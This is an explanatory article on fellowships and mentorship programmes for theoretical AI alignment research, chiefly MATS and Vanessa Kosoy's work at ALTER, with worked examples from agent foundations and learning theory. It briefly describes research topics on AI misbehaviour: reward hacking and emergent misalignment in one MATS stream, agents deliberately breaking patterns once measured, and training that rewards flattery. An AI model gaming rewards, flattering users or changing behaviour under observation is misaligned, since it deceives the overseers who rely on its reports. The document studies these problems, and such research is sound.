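# Fellowships and mentorship programmes that train researchers in theoretical AI alignment

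## What theoretical alignment research is and how fellowships teach it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their users want, even when the systems are far more capable than the users. *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, a notice for one of the field's early training programmes, defines it in almost those words. Many researchers approach the problem by experiment, training or probing existing models and measuring what changes. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on definitions, proofs and conceptual argument. Since about 2021 a handful of organisations have run fellowships for people who want to do this work. Fellows spend some weeks or months on a research problem, in most cases guided by a more experienced researcher, called a mentor.

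Theoretical alignment research is motivated by the concern that experiments on current systems may leave some questions unanswered. MATS, a Berkeley fellowship that trains both experimenters and theorists, advertises its theory track on the assumption that scaling up today's empirical methods will not settle some questions about agency, optimisation and trust. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician with her own theoretical research programme, argued in an interview with Petillo that enough trial and error will eventually produce highly capable agents, as evolution produced the human brain. She said that no comparable process pushes those agents towards human values, which are a small and unusual subset of the values a mind could have. Engineers could therefore build powerful agents long before they understand how to align them. This argument is most persuasive to people who expect such agents to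 differ a good deal from today's models, and much less so to people who think the lessons of current systems will carry over.

### A problem a newcomer might take on

Agent foundations is the part of theoretical alignment in which researchers try to develop a mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that model the world and pursue goals. They ask what makes an algorithm an agent, which kinds of agent are possible and what each kind can do.

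One question in the field is whether an agent that achieves every goal in some large set must contain a model of its environment. The answer matters because several proposals for keeping AI systems safe need an accurate model of the world for checking a system's plans, and building that model separately may be harder than training the system. If every capable agent contains such a model, researchers might be able to extract it.

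The question has no definite answer as it stands, because "agent", "goal" and "model" can each mean several things. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy informally described an agent as a system that has goals, learns models of its world and plans with them. That description makes the answer yes by definition, so there is nothing to prove.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) chose definitions that make a proof possible. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and picks an action, and fixed probabilities then determine which state comes next. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A goal can be a single condition to bring about now, at the next step or eventually, or a sequence of such conditions to meet in order. The number of conditions in the sequence is the goal's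 depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent itself is only a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about its insides. They do assume competence: on every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of the transition probabilities P, with a bound on the error. They then prove that anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can compute estimates that satisfy

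|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time and an agent performs as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0), competence at goals of depth 51 determines the transition's probability to within 0.1, and competence at depth 201 to within 0.05.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often one step of the repair succeeds. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: move left first and then see at most k successes in n attempts at the step, or move right first and then see more than k. A competent robot picks the likelier option, so its first move shows which one that is. The observer repeats this for every k from 0 to n. The robot goes right when k is small and left when k is large, switching near k = nP, where P is the step's probability of success. Dividing that k by n gives an estimate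 of P.

The result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also construct an agent that pursues only goals it must meet on its next step, and whose choices remain optimal whatever value between 0 and 1 a transition probability takes. An observer can't learn P from those choices, and the agent needs no world model. The theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model, but not whether the agent uses that model when it plans. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026) has since removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, written while working at Dovetail, a small paid fellowship in agent foundations.

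A beginner could learn as much from the definitions that fail as from the proof. People often cite the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the entropy of its environment acts deterministically. The "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Leonard Savage's representation theorem, a standard result in decision theory, fits beliefs and preferences to an agent's behaviour, but such a fit may be available even for an agent that acts at random, so it is no evidence that the agent has learned anything. Researchers still use the term "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics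 models, video generators and learned simulators among them.

### Why the training differs

A beginner in experimental machine learning can train a model, compare its score with a published one and find out fairly quickly whether an idea helped. Theorists have no such benchmark. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes the field's problems as lacking well-defined success criteria, and the task as finding definitions that researchers come to accept as capturing the relevant properties of AI systems. A fellow can therefore prove a correct theorem about the wrong definition, and because no test will reveal the mistake, someone with judgement has to notice it.

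Even experienced people find this hard. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of the PIBBSS fellowship, wrote in a comment on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that she had seen many intriguing lines of theoretical research fail to produce anything tangible because they lacked feedback loops. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that results typically take longer than in empirical research, and it expects many fellows to keep refining theirs after the programme ends.

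Few universities teach agent foundations, and until recently most people who learned it taught themselves. Kosoy, for example, earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then worked for years in software, mostly on computer vision. She began reading material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked on alignment before almost anyone else, and posted her own ideas on the forum LessWrong. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI paid her to continue. This route suits people with unusual persistence and plenty of spare time.

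MATS staff have tried to describe the sort of researcher that different kinds of training produce. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum handle), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and leaders of organisations in AI safety, and sorted researchers into types. Connectors link new theory to experiment, and use their own conceptual models to decide which experiments are worth running. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, is one example. Iterators, of whom Ethan Perez is the central example, advance an established agenda through experiments, with quick feedback and many trials. Amplifiers excel mainly as managers or communicators.

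Iterators develop predictably. A technically able person with a problem to work on and a community starts producing useful work fairly soon. Connectors take years to develop because, according to yams and colleagues, people only get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing it, preferably while arguing with professionals, who have little time to spare. Inexperienced Connectors contribute little in the meantime. Most of the organisations in the study wanted to hire Iterators, and few wanted Connectors without a strong record.

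The study measured what employers and funders wanted in 2024, not which research was worth doing. In an update based on 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, MATS found that technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over routine execution. The scheme also has no obvious place for pure theorists. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, while a fellow who spends a year on a theorem about agents may never do either, though both face a long apprenticeship and uncertain results.

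### Apprenticeship, incubator and course

Programmes have answered these difficulties in different ways. In an apprenticeship, the fellow works under one mentor, usually on a problem from the mentor's agenda. The mentor has already settled many questions about which definitions matter, and the fellow picks up that judgement by watching the mentor apply it week after week. MATS is the main example, and yams and colleagues call it a mentorship programme at its core. The drawback is that the mentor's agenda shapes who gets in. Kidd, himself at MATS, wrote that it selects fellows to suit established mentors, not for their original ideas, and he was unsurprised that most of them turn out to be Iterators.

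An incubator asks fellows to develop their own research agendas, with criticism and support from staff. Refine, which ran once, was an incubator. This format might produce directions that no existing mentor would have proposed, but the organisers must judge ideas that nobody, including the fellows themselves, yet knows how to judge.

The most familiar form is a course, which lets one expert teach many students, as at the research organisation Iliad. Courses work better for teaching mathematics than for teaching how to choose definitions, because a lecturer can present a proof to thirty people at once but can hardly criticise thirty half-formed research ideas. In practice organisers mix the forms, and did so well before the current programmes existed.

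### Programmes before 2022

MIRI held its first research workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012, with four participants, two of them from Google. According to MIRI (2013), they found a form of probabilistic logic that avoids many classical paradoxes of self-reference. Such workshops were for people who could already do the research, and in 2015 MIRI began to run introductory ones. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists six between May and August of that year, each three days long. They covered decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) and how an agent can reason about one more capable than itself. Kosoy attended the workshop of 29–31 May. Another introductory workshop, on 25–26 March 2017, was for technically trained people who had not worked much with MIRI before.

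Longer instruction came from the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which the institute ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. The fifth annual programme ran from 9 to 24 August 2019, so the first was in 2015. CFAR and MIRI offered mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers free board and lodging in Bodega Bay, California. Participants received rationality training and an introduction to MIRI's view of the problem, then spent several days doing research alongside its staff. The programme was mainly a course, and two weeks left little time to finish a piece of research. MIRI has since turned from theory towards policy.

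AI Safety Camp tried to run with almost no experts. The organisers' proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, described a pilot planned for 12–22 April 2018 on Gran Canaria, with agent foundations among its topics. Participants proposed projects and formed teams around the most popular. The camp had no teachers. Teams prepared online for about six weeks and could write to senior researchers for advice. According to the organisers' report on the pilot, they accepted 25 of 32 applicants, and four of those accepted could not come. The event cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant.

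A month later, the organisers reported that Christiano had funded one team to continue and that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. These outcomes are self-reported, and most participants already wanted to do such research, so it is hard to tell how much the camp contributed. Experts were also still scarce. Many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice, and teams had to find their own advisers. AI Safety Camp announced a second camp, with the same basic format, for 4–14 October 2018 in Prague.

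Late in 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with large-scale risks, began the first pilot of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), which again centred on a mentor. The name was accurate at the time, since one organiser described "alignment theory" as reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. SERI asked discussion leaders on an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising participants, then interviewed them. It paid those it chose to spend ten hours a week for six weeks working through a reading list and writing an explanation and extension of an existing research post. Those who did well went on to two months of research.

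Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, supported the pilot with $195,000. Its later page on the second cohort, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, dates that funding to November 2021. Every scholar had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, who had attended the last workshop on MIRI's list three years earlier. He supplied the reading list and the research problems, decided who advanced, and was to judge whether the research was good enough to justify running the programme again. The organisers already planned to recruit more mentors, and they had $1,008,127 for the second cohort.

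## The theory track of the MATS program

MATS grew from a pilot with one mentor in 2021 to a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It also dropped "theory" from its name. By the winter of 2023–24 the initials stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, MATS's analysis of admissions for summer 2026, expands them as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

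Theory remains one of seven tracks, the broad research areas to which people apply. The others are Empirical, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Each track contains several streams, each consisting of one mentor or team and the fellows they supervise.

### From application to offer

Applicants to the theory track for autumn 2026 began with a general application, in which they chose one or more tracks. MATS estimated that this took an hour or two. The form for the next cohort, winter 2027, takes longer. MATS asks for two answers of 200 to 600 words, up to three more for some tracks, the names of two referees, and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. MATS decides centrally who goes on to the second stage.

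In the summer 2026 round, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models scored the next stage against written rubrics. Applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a task allows it.

At the second stage, applicants choose and rank as many streams as they like. Each stream sets its own questions, which usually need only short answers, though some mentors want a research proposal. In the winter 2027 round, empirical applicants must first pass one or two standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, but theory applicants skip these.

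Mathematics counted for 7% of an empirical applicant's score in summer 2026, which suggests why theorists need a different route. Research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, and mathematics was a fifth of technical execution. For the theory track, MATS cares less about an applicant's background than about evidence that they can do hard formal work, preferably writing that the selectors can read. Successful applicants have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory.

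In the third stage, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a piece of work, and rank those they would accept. MATS then combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' to decide who gets an offer. Offers for autumn 2026 went out in late July, and those for winter 2027 are due in the first half of November.

The summer 2026 round was the first with a central review. In earlier rounds, MATS required a separate application to every stream, and mentors' tests followed no common standard. About 2,200 people applied in summer 2026, 1,059 advanced to stream applications, and about 120 received offers. MATS put roughly 63 more on a waiting list. In winter 2023–24, it had accepted 63 of 429 applicants, so the acceptance rate fell from 15% to about 5% in two and a half years.

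Of the 108 people who accepted a summer 2026 offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Eighteen joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. MATS concludes that the preference lists work. However, the figures cover all tracks, and an applicant set on agent foundations has fewer suitable streams than one who wants to run experiments on language models. Anyone who ranked more than two streams on the autumn 2026 theory list had to include a subject other than agent foundations.

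According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program runs from 28 September to 4 December in Berkeley and London, and fellows normally work 40 hours a week, most of them in Berkeley. Each submits a research plan about halfway through and presents the results at a symposium at the end. Theory fellows are expected to have produced something concrete by then, such as a paper, a formal result or a conceptual write-up. Some fellows stay on for a funded extension. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* announces that the next cohort will return to twelve weeks, with a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing and meals.

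### Two streams on agency

The autumn 2026 theory track lists eight streams, only two of which study agency itself. Abram Demski, an independent researcher best known for writing *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, leads one of the two. He asks when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another, and hopes the answer will clarify when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

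On his MATS stream page, *Abram Demski*, Demski argues that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it works. Nobody can prove a system safe without assumptions, but researchers can list the assumptions they need and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. He thinks intelligent systems make this unusually hard because observations of them generalise badly. A bridge doesn't change its behaviour because engineers have measured it, but an agent can break a previously reliable pattern, sometimes on purpose.

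He starts with an agent that has to trust itself, which he calls simpler but already difficult. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gives one reason. To trust its own reasoning, an agent that believes only what it can prove would like to prove, for any statement C, "if I can prove C, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this only when it can already prove C. So the agent can't endorse its own methods in general, even if they are sound. An agent that wants to build a more capable successor faces a similar problem, because it would have to endorse the successor's reasoning.

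Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and is now independent, leads the other agency stream. He thinks existing theories of agents describe groups of agents poorly, for example when agents model, threaten or merge with one another. The MATS page *Richard Ngo* lists some of his fellows' recent projects. One treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly shared and partly conflicting interests. Another applies evolutionary models of selection at several levels to circuits in neural networks.

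A third project concerns cooperation through proof, where Löb's theorem is a help rather than an obstacle. Two programs play a game in which each gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Each can read the other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of C exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The programs can prove this conditional by reading the code, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove C, and they cooperate. Agents in the world mostly have probabilities rather than proofs, so Ngo's fellows have worked on a probabilistic version of the argument.

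### Three streams on neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, wants to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. A single artificial neuron illustrates one of its ideas. The neuron multiplies its inputs by a list of weights w, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An experimenter could estimate its average output on random inputs by trying 10,000 of them and taking the mean. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a theorist can calculate the average from the weights alone as |w|/√(2π), or about 0.4 times the length of the weight vector, while the experimenter's estimate would typically be off by about 1.5%.

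The problem becomes hard with more layers because the outputs of the first layer are neither normal nor independent, and tracking every dependence between them takes too much computation. A theorist has to choose which dependences to keep and justify ignoring the rest. George Robinson, who used to work at ARC, also leads a MATS stream in London on this kind of estimation, though it is not on the autumn theory list. According to the MATS page *George Robinson*, his fellows can instead study the theory behind such arguments, including "no-coincidence" principles (roughly, that a striking mathematical pattern should have an explanation).

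Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, lead a stream on how neural networks represent the world. They founded the research organisation Simplex, and Riechers was once a MATS fellow. Their work draws on computational mechanics, a theory from physics about the internal states a system needs to predict a process.

*Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025) describes a test of the theory on a simple process. A hidden machine with three possible states emits a string of letters. An observer who sees only the letters can never be sure which state the machine is in, but can assign each state a probability and update the probabilities after every letter. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible strings form a fractal. Simplex trained transformers, the type of network behind most language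 models, on the strings alone and found the same fractal in their internal activations.

The researchers could find such a clean match because they built the process and knew its hidden states in advance, but no one knows the hidden states of the process that generates human writing. MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* suggests projects that would bring the work closer to practice, such as studying how networks learn from examples in a prompt or using the theory to check existing tools for finding features inside a model.

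The mentor of the third neural-network stream uses simplified models to build theories of deep learning. One such model is the "RL perceptron", a one-layer network that learns from rewards and is simple enough that equations can describe its whole course of learning. Fellows would extend it to study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. The stream also covers emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Applicants need to know the kind of mathematics used in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics.

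### Three streams on other questions

Fellows in one stream study when an AI system can prove that its output is correct. Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. For example, suppose a system claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. A checker can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three matrix-vector multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so twenty independent tests all miss the error less than once in a million. The fellows study much more general proof systems, which might let people check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Their work is mainly theoretical, but papers from the stream often pair a theorem with an experiment on a frontier model or a tiny one.

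Another stream concerns conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions where people seem to make progress by argument but nobody can check the answers against a known truth. Its mentors expect AI systems to give advice soon on questions such as how to organise society or how to align later systems. Developers already have strong incentives to improve coding and some kinds of forecasting, so the mentors want to improve skills that ordinary training may neglect or even damage, for instance by rewarding flattery. They also welcome work on acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate or affect each other still coordinate by reasoning about each other's choices.

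The last stream is about AI welfare. Fellows study what makes something a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and how to tell whether an AI system is one. They can begin this philosophical work without any theory of deep learning, but may need some to judge whether a particular system qualifies.

### What the mentors ask for and offer

Mentors set their own terms, and some have published more detail than others.

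| Stream | Background sought | Regular contact | How the project is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | Proofs, probability and expected utility theory, plus philosophical skill | One hour one-to-one and a two-hour group meeting each week | Fellow and mentor settle on a topic by week two |
| Ngo | No set qualifications; clear and curious thinking | In person about two days a week | Fellow has wide freedom, after discussion |
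| ARC | Strong mathematics | At least one hour a week, often two or three | Fellow and mentor decide, within ARC's research goals |
| Riechers and Shai | Substantial research or engineering experience | In-person introduction, then weekly meetings | Fellow leads a relevant project of their choice |
| AI welfare | Own ideas about the subject | One hour a week online | Fellow and mentor talk through ideas |

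Demski describes fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He says someone excellent at one and poor at the other could still do acceptably, but a philosopher without mathematics would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician without philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving. He also prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before receiving its information.

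On his main stream page, Ngo offers one or two hours of individual meetings a week and asks for no particular training. But on another version of the page, he asks for people with strong mathematical backgrounds who have read his work on coalitional agency, the idea that an agent can be understood as a coalition of smaller ones.

None of these mentors simply assigns a topic, though some empirical mentors in the same cohort do, including one who sets the direction of a cybersecurity project and leaves fellows to choose their tactics. Theorists have a good reason to negotiate the topic, since a fellow will probably not persist with a definition they find uninteresting. But negotiation takes time, and a fellow of Demski's who settles on a topic at the end of week two has eight weeks left to find the right definitions and prove something about them. Three hours of meetings a week add up to 30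 of the program's 400 hours of work. For most of the remaining time, the fellow must decide alone whether the approach is any good.

### How the theory share changed

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations, led no stream in winter 2023–24. MATS's own retrospective on that cohort, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives 20 mentors in its summary but lists 23 by name. Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda has its own section below, is the clearest agent foundations mentor on the list. Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton have worked on how agents bargain and cooperate, so a generous count of agent foundations mentors would be three of the 23. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* does not list Kosoy as a mentor, so people who chose their streams from that announcement would have found no agent foundations.

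According to *MATS mentor selection*, agency was one of five tracks in winter 2024–25, alongside oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, and governance and strategy. By 2026, MATS had put agency in a broader theory track. In May 2026, MATS listed seven distinct theory streams, and only Demski's was about agency. Three were about neural networks: ARC's, Lee Sharkey's on methods for reverse-engineering models, and one on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. The other three covered AI welfare, formal methods for security, and ways to improve collective human reasoning. The later list of eight includes both Ngo and Demski.

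Agency has remained a small part of MATS as the program has grown, and "theory" has come to cover subjects with little in common except that they rely more on argument than on experiment. Stream lists are a rough measure, because one mentor may take six fellows and another only one. Still, readers who expect the theory track to focus on agent foundations will find that most of it covers other subjects.

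MATS's choice of mentors largely determines how much of the programme is theory. In winter 2023–24 its executive team chose mentors based on how much their agendas might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of those agendas, how experienced the mentors were, and what they would otherwise do. The team also considered whether an agenda might lead to a new paradigm, which favours theory, and how its choices would shape the field. MATS had about 60 fellows at the time and the whole field perhaps 500 technical researchers, so a few mentor appointments could noticeably shift the field's direction.

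MATS also lacked the money to admit everyone the mentors wanted, so its executive team gave out places one at a time according to how much an extra fellow would be worth with each mentor. A new mentor's first fellow might rank above an established mentor's eighth. This helps small subjects get started but does little to make them large. The number of fellows MATS could afford depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors.

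### The winter of 2023–24

Rocket and colleagues reported on 63 fellows, five of them entirely remote. At the closing symposium, 52% of presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Rocket and colleagues considered this share too high and planned to reduce it. They also planned an advisory board to help choose mentors, and MATS used advisers' ratings for the winter 2024–25 cohort.

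On average, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.2 out of 10 and their mentorship at 8.1, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending the program to other researchers at 8.2. These scores show that participants were satisfied, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the research. They may also be inflated, because MATS collected them from people who hoped to keep working in a small field where it has influence. The averages cover the whole cohort, in which few fellows did theory.

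The fellows' estimates of their own progress are more informative. On a ten-point scale, they reported improving by 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste, meaning judgement about which questions to pursue, which assumptions to test and when to give up. Theorists need taste most, but it improved least of the three, which fits the view that it takes years to develop. The differences are small, though, and people who learn more about a subject may also judge their own taste more harshly.

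Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 41% could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company. These are forecasts by people who had selected the fellows themselves, and both outcomes are rewards for experimental work. The program's main assignments may also suit experimenters better. Halfway through, each fellow submitted a research plan, which alumni marked partly on whether its goals were specific, measurable and tied to a deadline. Such goals are easier to set when the aim is a benchmark result than when it is a good definition.

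For 95% of mentors, time spent on another fellow would have come out of their own projects. The median fellow reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor, and a few had much less. One fellow described remote meetings of 20 to 30 minutes in the last weeks, with hardly any help on the project itself.

### What research managers do

To save mentors' time, MATS employs research managers who meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. They track progress, help fellows who are stuck, coordinate projects and assist with grant applications. One is a former analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, and another is a neuroscience PhD who spent twelve years studying users at Google.

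The role grew out of a trial in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, whose fellows do experimental work. Every week, a staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. He said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins. MATS extended the system to the next cohort, where the median fellow said it helped them get 10% more done and valued it at $1,000. The median mentor reported the same gain and valued the system at $3,000.

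The trial worked in a setting where a weekly summary can include most of what a mentor needs to know. If an experiment has stalled because a fellow lacks computing power or can't find a bug, the manager can say so in a sentence. But the manager would have to understand the mathematics and its purpose to notice that a theorist is proving sound theorems about the wrong definition. A manager can still help a theorist by encouraging them to write up a half-formed idea or to ask the mentor an awkward question before the next meeting. One fellow in the winter cohort, whose mentor followed the project only in outline, said they got enough guidance from another fellow, the research manager and conversations with others.

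Judging definitions requires other researchers who work on the same problems, and theory streams differ in how many of them fellows can work with. Fellows at ARC work in its offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with its researchers or learning about their work. Demski's fellows get similar contact on a smaller scale through a weekly group meeting, which outside collaborators may join.

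## Vanessa Kosoy's group and the ALTER association

Vanessa Kosoy, who led the clearest agent foundations stream in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, does her research in a very small group outside MATS. For several years the group was part of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity that David Manheim founded and directs. Kosoy sat on its board. ALTER does not seem to have run its own fellowship, since its updates from 2022, 2025 and 2026 mention none. It hired a mathematician to work on Kosoy's research programme and offered a prize for contributions to it. People who wanted Kosoy to train them applied to MATS or, later, to PIBBSS.

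Theory has been only one part of ALTER's work. Manheim began setting up the charity in 2021, and ALTER's mid-2022 update described plans for a conference to introduce Israeli academics and graduate students to AI safety. In late 2025, ALTER announced an annual prize for safety research done in Israel, in theory or any other branch. By mid-2026 it worked mainly on AI policy and technical standards, with smaller projects in biosecurity and a campaign to iodise Israeli salt (ALTER, 2026).

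### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. Its main tools come from learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs. She hopes that researchers will eventually use the theory to define an aligned agent precisely and to prove, under stated assumptions, that a particular design meets the definition. An early statement of the agenda won the $7,500 first prize in a 2018 competition for alignment research. The organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, found the statement much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic.

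The agenda starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, partly because some of the programs never finish and no general method can tell which. AIXI also assumes that one of its programs describes the world exactly. An agent inside the world can't contain such a description, because the world includes the agent and much else. The problem is worst when two agents meet, because each would have to be larger than the other to contain a complete model of it.

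Kosoy and Alex Appel, a researcher who works with her, developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes part of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent judges each plan by the worst result that the hypothesis allows. Suppose a main road always takes 30 minutes, while a shortcut takes anywhere from 10 to 50 depending on what a rival does. An ordinary Bayesian agent would put probabilities on the rival's choices and might take the shortcut. An infra-Bayesian agent with no idea what the rival will do takes the main road, because its worst case is 30 minutes rather than 50. The agent doesn't need a model of the rival, though it may lose time if the rival is harmless.

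Kosoy told Petillo that the theory also handles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. The agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent, so it needs a way to reason without a full model. Kosoy has shown that an infra-Bayesian agent behaves optimally in such problems, which here means taking only the first box.

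Kosoy argues for doing this work before there is much data because a trend measured on today's systems can break without warning when the systems change, and only a theory could show where. Algorithms are also mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without waiting for experiments. But as she acknowledges, nobody has a good theory of why neural networks learn as well as they do. Until someone finds one, her theorems apply to idealised agents and not to the systems that companies sell. She has suggested that engineers might instead build new algorithms from her theory, or design them by analogy with algorithms it covers.

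The learning-theoretic agenda needs time to produce a theory of alignment. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, but MIRI turned to policy because its leaders thought there was too little time left to develop such a theory. Someone who shares MIRI's forecast has much less reason to train for the agenda, even if the mathematics is good.

### One problem in detail

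One branch of the agenda, compositional learning theory, is about how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. A model of one part will usually leave several outcomes open, because it ignores the other parts. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studied how well a learner can do with hypotheses that allow several outcomes.

The ordinary version of the problem is easy. A learner has 1,000 hypotheses, one of which is true, and each predicts a single label for each question. On each round the learner goes with the majority of the remaining hypotheses, then sees the right label. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many rounds there are.

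Now imagine a lamp with unlimited buttons. Each button can turn the lamp red or green, in no predictable pattern, except for one faulty button that always gives red. The learner doesn't know which button is faulty. Someone presses buttons N times, and before each press the learner says which colours are possible. The answer is a mistake if it leaves out the colour that appears or includes a colour that the button can't produce.

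The learner sees the first kind of mistake at once but never sees the second. If a button has given red ten times, "red or green" may have been wrong ten times or not at all. A sensible strategy is to answer "red or green" for the first k presses of a button and then, if green has never appeared, switch to "red". The faulty button costs the learner k mistakes. Each normal button costs at most one, when green finally appears after the switch, and the learner needs k presses of a button before switching. The total is therefore at most

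k + N/k

This is smallest when k = √N, which gives 2√N. Over 10,000 presses the learner makes at most 200 mistakes.

A trainee would also have to prove that no strategy does much better. Suppose an opponent who knows the learner's strategy chooses the presses and the colours. The opponent presses one button repeatedly, showing red. If the learner answers "red or green" √N times, the opponent declares that this was the faulty button, which makes all those answers wrong. If the learner says "red" sooner, the opponent shows green, so the learner has made a mistake, and the opponent moves to a new button. Each button takes at most √N presses, so either way the learner makes about √N mistakes.

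Kosoy's theorem covers every class of hypotheses. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of unavoidable mistakes either stays bounded, grows like √N as with the lamp, or grows in proportion to N. As with the lamp, proving it takes skill in finding a strategy and an opponent to match it, but for hypotheses about which the prover knows nothing in advance.

The theorem may still address the wrong version of the problem. In a comment on the paper, Kosoy wrote that her attempts to derive computationally efficient compositional algorithms from the framework had not yet produced much. Her results on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, suggested that an easier version, where the learner predicts a single label, was more natural. In that version, the learner would only have to name a colour that the button can produce, so "red" would never be wrong and the lamp would pose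 no problem.

### Looking for people who needed no teaching

ALTER first looked for mathematicians who could already do this kind of work. In April 2022 it advertised a full-time remote post in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. Applicants needed a record of proving original theorems, but not a doctorate. The salary was between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, based on American academic salaries. The researcher could choose any of the agenda's open problems and would have to make progress with "minimal or no guidance". By June a candidate had accepted the job.

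The money for the post came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, ALTER received $320,000 from the Future Fund, most of which was later returned. Lightspeed Grants gave $316,900 specifically for learning-theoretic research.

In September 2022 ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by October 2023. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Kosoy would choose three finalists and judges would score each out of 16, with no prize for a score below 12. She mainly wanted to find people to hire, and thought it an advantage that the contest would pick out those who could work with little guidance. ALTER therefore promised entrants no mentoring, although Kosoy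 expected to comment on well-written proposals.

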